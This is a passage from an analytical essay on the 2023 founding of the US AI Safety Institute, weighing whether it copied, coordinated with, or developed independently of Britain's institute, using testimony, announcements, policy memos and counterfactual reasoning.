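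Some of this resemblance can be explained without Britain. NIST does not regulate, so an office inside it was unlikely to have regulatory powers whatever Britain did. The comparison also dates from October 2024, six months after the institutes became partners, and the American institute had narrowed its focus by then. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that it was focused on "the underlying frontier models". In November 2023, its duties had also included watermarks, privacy and discrimination.

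The two bodies looked less alike when they were founded. The table draws on Britain's founding paper, the testimony to MPs, and the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It gives later dates where the American institute had nothing to list at first.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce, through NIST |
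| Money | £100 million over two financial years, with funding to continue at the 2024–25 level until the end of the decade | No budget at the announcement; up to $10 million in March 2024 |
| Staff | The taskforce's research team, with Hogarth as chair | No director until February 2024 |
| Recruitment | Researchers hired from companies and universities; companies had offered to second staff | NIST's existing experts, with outside help through a consortium |
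| Access to models | Pledges from three companies, with detailed agreements under negotiation | No agreements until August 2024 |
| In-house testing | The first of its three functions, with a team already at work | One function among several, with no team yet |
| Standards work | Support for common standards and good practice in evaluation | A central task, covering safety, security, testing and the authentication of AI-generated content |

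Britain turned an existing team into a permanent institution, while the United States added a new office to an existing standards agency. Harris's description of the American institute fits this difference. In the speech, quoted by MeriTalk, she said it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", whereas Sunak had promised that the British institute would examine and test new types of AI itself.

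The United States had no British model to copy for one task, writing technical guidance for regulators. Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, pointed out that the American institute would do this and asked whether the British one would too. Mian said it was too early to give a definite answer. Clark suggested that this left Britain behind.

Despite these differences, the Americans could still have copied Britain, but only the name and the general idea of a government body that tests frontier models.

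### Was there anything to learn from?

The Americans could not have learned from the UK institute's results, because the institute did not exist when Harris spoke. By February 2024, according to Hogarth, it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release, but the United States had committed to creating its own institute three months earlier.

The taskforce also planned to show its first results on the opening day of the summit, in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Harris announced the American institute in London that same day, so the demonstrations came too late to persuade her colleagues, unless the British had shown them the work in advance. Mian told MPs that much of the work had not been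 peer reviewed.

The taskforce also had limited experience of getting access to models. Sunak had boasted of "privileged access", but Clifford said the agreements with the three companies were very complex and still being negotiated.

The taskforce had shown that a government could hire these people. British officials had worried about this, and Mian said they were "pleasantly surprised" by the quality of the recruits. An American official could have learned this from the taskforce's published reports or from Clifford's team. This is the most plausible version of the learning argument, because it requires only that the Americans saw Britain build a team quickly, not that they saw it find anything dangerous in a model.

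Yet the Americans did not follow the British method of hiring researchers first and creating an institute afterwards. Perhaps American officials saw the value of this approach but lacked the money to apply it, or they may not have paid much attention to how the British taskforce worked.

Emulation fits the record better than learning does. The Americans acted within days, matched the most visible feature of the British plan, and made their announcement before they had a budget or a director. But emulation also requires them to have seen Britain as an example of what a responsible government does, and their public statements suggest otherwise. Harris presented American policy on the government's own use of AI as a model for the world. Such statements are weak evidence, because a vice president speaking in London would be unlikely to say that the United States had taken the idea from Britain.

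### What the order left out

Neither Biden's order nor the Commerce Department's announcement of it mentioned an institute. Supporters of the copying argument can infer more from this than the fourth premise states. If the Americans had been planning an institute for months, 30 October was an ideal time to announce it. One would expect the omission if they had added the institute at the last minute, after hearing Sunak.

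An equally simple explanation is that the White House was saving the news for Harris. On the day of Sunak's speech, Allen said that Harris's speech would cover the "steps we are taking, alongside our allies and partners", without naming any. NIST also had its web page for consortium applicants up by 31 October, five days after Sunak's speech. That is very little time to invent an institute, get the White House to approve it and design a consortium.

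The fact that the order did not require an institute is also weaker evidence of copying than it seems. The order gave the Commerce Department enough new work to make an institute useful, so the department had a reason to create one regardless of what Britain had done.

### Who has said that the Americans copied

The plainest published claim that the United States copied Britain appeared on the day of the American announcement. In *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, the journalist Stickings (2023) wrote that the United States was "imitating" Sunak's move of the previous week. He knew the order of the two public announcements and quoted a White House official on the purpose of Harris's speech, but he cited nobody on how the Americans had decided to create an institute. "Imitating" therefore seems to be his own inference from the dates.

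People who repeat the claim sometimes cite a Reuters report by Sandle and Shepardson. Sandle and Shepardson describe Raimondo's announcement, the planned partnership and Biden's order, but they do not suggest that either country copied the other.

Mian and Clifford were much better placed to know. They had dealt with American officials for weeks, and they had several chances at the hearing on 8 November to say that the United States had followed Britain. Saying so would have helped them, because the MPs were pressing them on whether Britain was falling behind. Clifford said that Raimondo had given a "full-throated endorsement" of British leadership, and Mian said that Britain was "a good bit ahead" of many similar countries, but neither said that the American institute was modelled on the British one. They may have been protecting a relationship, and Clifford had declined to discuss the content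 of negotiations. Even so, their silence is slight evidence against copying.

Araujo and his co-authors write in their summary that Britain and the United States announced their institutes in the same month and that five other jurisdictions followed. This makes the two countries look more like joint pioneers than leader and follower. However, the researchers did not witness the founding of the institutes, and their grouping by shared features is not meant to establish who influenced whom.

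British officials wanted other countries to copy them. On 1 November an official told Sifted that the British would spend the next day trying to persuade other governments to set up their own national institutes (*The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, 2023). They might have privately made the same case to Washington earlier in the autumn. A record of such a conversation would be the best evidence of British influence, but nobody seems to have published one.

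### Competing to lead

The Americans may have resented the attention the British plan was getting more than they admired the plan. A White House official told Stickings that Harris's speech was meant to "re-assert US global leadership on AI". Bloomberg reported that she delivered it away from the summit to get more press attention. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* mentions a debate over whether the Americans had upstaged Britain.

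This was not competition in the strict sense, because the United States seems to have had little business to lose to a British testing office. The British AI industry had attracted $4.4 billion of investment the year before, less than a tenth of the American total, and most of the companies the institutes would test were American.

Rivalry over prestige is a more believable motive, and it would still count as British influence. If the Americans created an institute because they did not want Britain to have the only one, then the British announcement caused the American one. But both governments denied any tension. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development", and his officials were about to ask other countries to do the same thing. The Americans may still have wanted to lead, but the British plan to ask others to follow makes their announcement look less like an attempt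 to upstage Britain.

Rivalry also explains Harris's London speech better than it explains the institute. According to the White House, she was announcing draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI, 31 new signatories to an American declaration on military AI, and more than $200 million in commitments from ten foundations. She could have asserted American leadership with these alone. But once Britain had promised an AI Safety Institute, her officials may still have felt that the list would look incomplete without an American one.

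### If Britain had announced no institute

Suppose Sunak had not planned an institute or mentioned one in his speech on 26 October, but the taskforce had continued its work, the summit had gone ahead, and Biden had signed the same order. Which of the five parts of the American decision would still have appeared?

The function would probably have existed without the British example, though perhaps later and in a smaller form. NIST would still have had to write guidelines for testing and help to provide test environments. Governments at Bletchley would still have discussed outside tests of the models developed within their borders, and somebody in Washington would have had to take responsibility for testing the American models. An existing NIST programme might have grown into that role without being called an institute.

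The institute's name is the part most likely to have been different without Britain's example. "AI Safety Institute" was a plausible, though not obvious, choice for the Americans. But if the official who spoke to Bloomberg was right that they had been planning an institute for months, they may already have had the name.

Harris would still have spoken in London on 1 November, because the summit set the date and her office had announced the speech. It is less certain that she would have had a testing body to announce. The organisational form would hardly have changed, since NIST was in charge of the work under the order and already used consortia. The partnership could not have linked two institutes, but NIST could have made a similar arrangement with the taskforce, which had the researchers and the pledges of access.

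If Britain had set up no taskforce and held no summit in 2023, the Americans would have had no reason to announce anything in London on 1 November and no British testers to work with. They would also have lacked the Bletchley agreement on government testing and the example of a government that had managed to hire a research team. Biden's order would still have given NIST its tasks, but NIST might have carried them out by writing guidance for companies and leaving the testing to them.

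## The case for a domestic or a jointly arranged origin

NIST was measuring AI systems long before Britain had a taskforce, which supports the view that the United States would have created something like its institute on its own. By June 2023, the British and American governments had also promised to cooperate on AI, which supports the view that they arranged their institutes together.

The argument for a parallel response goes as follows:

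1. NIST already had a programme for measuring and testing AI.
2. Americans had proposed government testing of advanced models before October 2023.
3. Biden's order gave NIST new work that somebody had to organise.
4. The United States would therefore probably have created a similar unit without Britain.

### NIST before the institute

NIST ran the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a central test that let developers compare their facial recognition systems. In January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, and that June it set up a public working group of outside volunteers to help apply the framework to generative AI. Elham Tabassi, who had led work on the framework, later became the institute's first chief technology officer. The day after Harris's speech, NIST said the institute would build on work already under way and support use of the framework.

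NIST's AI programme was small, however. In April 2023 the AI company Anthropic sent out a memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, that compared the agency's budget requests with what it received. Congress had apparently not fully met a request for AI money or staff since the one for 2020. Anthropic recommended another $15 million and 22 posts, which would have doubled NIST's AI staff. NIST itself had asked for only $5 million more for 2024.

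The memo also supports the second premise. It proposed that NIST run a voluntary testbed for large language models, similar to the face recognition test, to help developers "catch risks prior to public deployment". The US institute began doing something close to this in late 2024.

Anthropic published *An AI Policy Tool for Today* on 20 April 2023, four days before Britain announced £100 million for its taskforce. Araujo and colleagues report that people typically credit Britain with the idea of a safety institute, and they trace the idea to that taskforce. But the April announcement was mainly about industry and public services. At that point, the American proposal was closer to a safety institute than the British plan.

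Anthropic was an interested party. It presented its idea as simpler than creating a new agency to regulate AI, and expected independent testing to increase public trust in AI products. But American officials were looking for such ideas. In May the White House announced plans that included safety assessments of AI; the Washington think tank CNAS annotated the announcement in *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Anthropic replied that June that no robust process existed for evaluating advanced systems, and summarised its reply in *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*. The Commerce Department had therefore been told of both the problem and a possible solution months before Sunak's speech.

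### How the White House wrote the order

The work behind the order also began in the spring. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes how Biden's science adviser brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show the president what AI could do. Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff, led the effort that produced both the July commitments and the order, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, Common Sense Media's later announcement that it was hiring him.

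An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023) describes months of meetings, including two at which the cabinet discussed AI. Reed said Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog. This concern about fakes led Biden to make watermarking a priority. Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House to deal with harms AI was already causing. These domestic pressures help explain why the American institute's first duties included guidance on watermarks and discrimination.

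Biden met his aides to finalise the order on Thursday 26 October, the same day Sunak gave his speech. The White House had been preparing the order for months, so the order's testing tasks can hardly have been a response to that speech. But the order left out the institute, and officials could have taken that idea from Sunak. If they did, they heard it just as they were finishing the order.

The think tank RAND also helped draft the order. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, accused RAND of playing an "outsized role", particularly in the section that contains NIST's tasks. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. RAND's spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote, without listing them, that the order included all six recommendations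 that a RAND official had made to the Senate on 19 September, five weeks before Sunak's speech.

The letter is highly partisan, and much of it accuses the administration of planning censorship. But even by RAND's milder account, Americans outside government proposed parts of the order. That account does not show that RAND suggested an institute.

### Why an institute?

The argument's weakest step is from the third premise to the conclusion, because a need for testing did not require a new institute, let alone one with that name. NIST had run the face recognition test without creating a new institute. Anthropic, for example, proposed more staff, more money and a testbed, all of which NIST could have added to its existing programme.

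Supporters can reply that a separate office had practical advantages. In the interview published by CSIS, Gregory Allen told Elizabeth Kelly that the July commitments had made him wonder who in the US government was qualified to test the companies' models. An office with a director would give companies someone to deal with and might attract researchers who would not join a standards programme. Kelly described the institute as a "nimble startup" inside government.

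Rob Reich, who became a senior adviser in April 2024, similarly recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that the team was funded with "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford kept paying him while he was on loan to the government. But he and Kelly were describing an office that already existed. They gave good reasons for having one, but did not say that anyone had considered them in October 2023.

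A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the argument leaves unexplained. Suppose that, without Britain's example, there was an 80% chance that the US government would start testing frontier models. If it did, there was a 50% chance that it would create a new body for the purpose, and then a 30% chance that it would call that body the AI Safety Institute. The chance of all three is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%

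A low figure does not refute the parallel-response argument, because almost any exact outcome looks unlikely in advance, and the rival explanations would also score well below 100%. But even if American testing was coming, the argument may not adequately explain the institute or its name.

### A domestic cause or a shared shock

A parallel response can come from a purely domestic cause, such as a gap in NIST's programme, or from a shared shock. If the cause was purely domestic, there should be American plans for testing general-purpose models that were not prompted by ChatGPT, perhaps because they predated its release in November 2022, and Britain would have had no particular reason to act at the same time. If the cause was a shared shock, both governments should have started soon after it and given it as their reason, and other governments should have started looking for a response too.

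The record better supports the view that both governments were reacting to the same shock. Levy attributes the American effort to ChatGPT, which had "stunned the world". Prabhakar's demonstration to Biden came in the same month that Britain announced its taskforce. NIST's modest budget request for 2024 suggests that the agency was not yet planning a large programme for testing frontier models. Both governments also lacked a way to find out what AI companies were building. Matt Clifford told TIME that governments had protocols for talking to each other, but until 2023 had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

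Other governments responded in different ways. On 1 November 2023 Sifted reported that the European Union wanted a "permanent research structure" under its AI Act, and that France expected existing centres of expertise to connect with the new institutes. The Dutch digitisation minister preferred that companies pool their safety research in something more like the UN's climate panel. A shared shock explains why so many governments wanted to understand frontier models, but not why two of them chose almost the same name. Domestic conditions explain why the American institute was at NIST and had a consortium.

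The two governments may also have listened to the same people. Anthropic ended its memo by offering to discuss measurement with policymakers "both in the United States and abroad", and it was one of the companies that promised the British taskforce access to models. If Anthropic or another company persuaded both governments, Galton's problem arises again, because the two cases are not independent. Minutes of those companies' meetings with each government in the spring and summer of 2023 would help to establish whether a common adviser persuaded both governments or both were reacting to ChatGPT.

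### The argument for coordination

The rival argument is that the two governments probably planned matching institutes together. The governments agreed in June 2023 to cooperate on AI, their officials talked often before the summit, and the Americans promised a partnership on the day they announced their institute.

Biden and Sunak issued the June agreement, *The Atlantic Declaration* (Biden administration, 2023), during Sunak's visit to Washington. According to Bloomberg, Sunak also sought Biden's backing for the summit during the visit. In the declaration, the two governments promised to "accelerate" cooperation on AI, with a focus on developing it safely. The United States welcomed the British summit, which was to explore ways "to evaluate and monitor risks from AI", and promised to attend "at a high level". Senior White House and Downing Street officials would meet twice a year to advance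 the whole agreement.

The passages on AI do not mention an institute, although the two governments were specific about other plans. They promised a council of technology investors within twelve months and a "data bridge" for moving personal data between the countries. If they had already agreed on matching AI institutes, one would expect at least a hint. The United States also said it was working on its own approach to the risks of AI and would consult companies, researchers and allies. This suggests that, at least in June, the two countries were running separate efforts and keeping in regular contact.

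By October the contacts were closer. A government insider told the Financial Times that the organisers had four main goals for the summit, including the creation of an AI Safety Institute, according to The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*. Hosts usually discuss their goals with important guests, so American officials had probably heard about this one. The two countries were also working together in the G7, which published a code of conduct for AI developers that week. The US Department of Commerce credits Raimondo with a leading role in shaping the code.

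The promise of a partnership is the best evidence of coordination. Reuters' *U.S. to launch its own AI Safety Institute* reported that Raimondo promised a formal partnership with a British institute in the same speech in which she told the summit about the American one. She is unlikely to have done so without asking the British first, so there was almost certainly some agreement before 1 November. It may have been only an agreement in principle, which officials can reach in a single telephone call, and the two governments took another five months to sign their memorandum.

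The two governments could also have agreed on a partnership without planning the institutes together. Even if the Americans did tell Britain of their plan months earlier, as the unnamed British official said, that would show only that Britain knew about the plan, not that it helped make it. An unnamed American official told Bloomberg that the two governments had worked very closely on the summit and the "policy roll-outs", a phrase that suggests they coordinated timing and publicity more than design.

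Some evidence also counts against joint planning. Michelle Donelan told Sifted on the day of the American announcement that "We've all been doing our individual work in silos", and that this had to stop. She was arguing for cooperation and may have exaggerated, but this would be an odd way to describe institutes that she and Raimondo had designed together. The Institute for Government wrote that the summit's organisers did not have confirmation from key delegates until very late, and that America's "assertive positioning" beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight. The founding plans do not divide the work between the institutes, as joint planners might have done. NIST described aligning tests with allied countries as a future task.

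#### Why contact is not enough

The calls before the summit do little to show whether the Americans coordinated with Britain or copied its plan. Copying would also have led to contact before an announcement, since the Americans needed some way to learn about the plan.

Evidence that each government changed its plan to suit the other's would distinguish coordination from British influence. For example, drafts showing that British officials altered their institute's tasks after American comments, and that the Americans altered theirs after British ones, would support coordination. If only the Americans made changes, that would look more like British influence. There is little evidence that the two governments coordinated the founding of the institutes, as opposed to the partnership.

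### What officials remember

The officials involved have talked more about the institute's purpose than its origin. At Bletchley, Raimondo traced the American approach to the July commitments and the order, in remarks published by the Department of Commerce. When she signed the memorandum, she explained the origin of the partnership, not the institute. As the commerce secretary responsible for both, she had a strong reason to present them as a success for her department.

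In July 2024, Allen asked Kelly whether the institute concentrated on the most advanced AI. She said it did, partly because of "our origin story, as we think about the president's executive order". This supports a domestic origin, but she was explaining the institute's focus and had not been asked whose idea the institute was. She had also been, in her own words, "one of the driving forces" behind the order, so she was partly crediting her own work. When Allen later said that Britain had been the first to announce an institute, she neither disputed it nor called the British institute a model, but she praised the British for building tests that the Americans could use.

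In a March 2025 talk, Reich gave a different domestic reason, saying that the government created the institute mainly to design and run the tests that companies had accepted in their voluntary commitments. He recalled that Britain announced its institute first and that Harris then announced that the United States "would create one as well", but he did not say that the first announcement caused the second.

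Reich had left the government by then and had less reason than Kelly to promote the order. But he joined five months after the institute was announced, so he probably learned about its founding from colleagues. He also remembered the 2023 commitments as giving the government access to unreleased models, but the published text did not promise this. He may have been thinking of the agreements the institute signed later. His account and Kelly's are compatible, since Reed's team produced both the commitments and the order.

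The published recollections of White House staff are about the order. Reed described Biden's worries about fake images and voice cloning, and said that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had added to them. On the British side, Clifford told the House of Commons committee that he was about to return to the private sector, so he had no government job to protect. But he had helped to design the British taskforce and later became vice-chair of the advisory board of Britain's institute, so the fact that he did not claim the American institute as a British success is more informative than a denial from Raimondo would have been.

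### No order, or no summit

If Biden had signed no order on AI in 2023 and everything else had stayed the same, NIST would have had no 270-day deadline, and the Commerce Department would have lost its stated reason for creating the institute. But the companies would still have made their commitments, the 2020 law would still have let NIST work on AI, and Harris would still have gone to London. No funding would have been lost either, because the order gave the institute none.

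Harris could therefore still have announced an institute, though NIST would have had less for it to do at first. Whether she would have done so depends on how much the order mattered compared with the summit and Britain's plans. If the order was the main cause, she would probably have announced only the rules for federal agencies and the other items on her list.

If Biden had signed the order and Sunak had announced his institute, but Britain had not held a summit, NIST would have had the same work and deadlines, and would probably have needed a testing team by spring 2024. The administration might have waited for NIST to find a director and some money, and by then it could have looked at the British institute's first results.

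The two countries could have formed a partnership without the summit, since the Atlantic Declaration already provided for regular meetings and cooperation on AI. The summit therefore best explains the date, while the order and the commitments explain more of the work. Neither thought experiment shows where the name came from. Without a summit on "AI safety", officials might have been less likely to use the phrase, but they could still have borrowed it from Sunak.

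### The missing records

A few documents could settle most of this:

- **Decision memos:** a dated paper asking Raimondo or the White House to approve an institute would show when the Americans decided and what reasons they had.
- **Drafts of the order:** if an early draft included an institute that officials later removed, the idea was probably American or at least older than Sunak's speech.
- **Drafts of Harris's speech and the fact sheet:** these would show when the institute first appeared, and whether it had another name.
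- **Emails and notes of calls with Britain:** these might show which side mentioned an institute first. Minutes of meetings under the Atlantic Declaration could help too, if any took place before November 2023.
- **British papers:** these would show when ministers decided to turn the taskforce into an institute, and what they knew about American plans at the time.

An American memo from September 2023 proposing an "AI Safety Institute" would show that the Americans did not copy the name from Sunak's speech, but they might still have heard it from British officials in August. Historians would need the British records as well.

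The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe how the White House hired Ben Buchanan, whom Reich calls one of the order's chief architects. Those documents concern his appointment and salary, not the founding of the institute. Cruz asked RAND to provide, by 27 September 2024, documents on its part in the order, and any it supplied might show whether RAND's drafts included an institute.

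The Commerce Department's papers are open to requests under the same act, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations that are less than 25 years old. Biden's and Harris's official papers become open to requests in January 2030, five years after they left office, although a president can restrict some of them for up to 12 years. Britain normally transfers its historical records to the National Archives after 20 years, and can refuse earlier requests to protect policy-making or foreign relations. It would be quicker to interview Raimondo, Reed, Kelly and Clifford. A historian could ask each of them when they first heard about an American institute, and from whom, and compare their answers.
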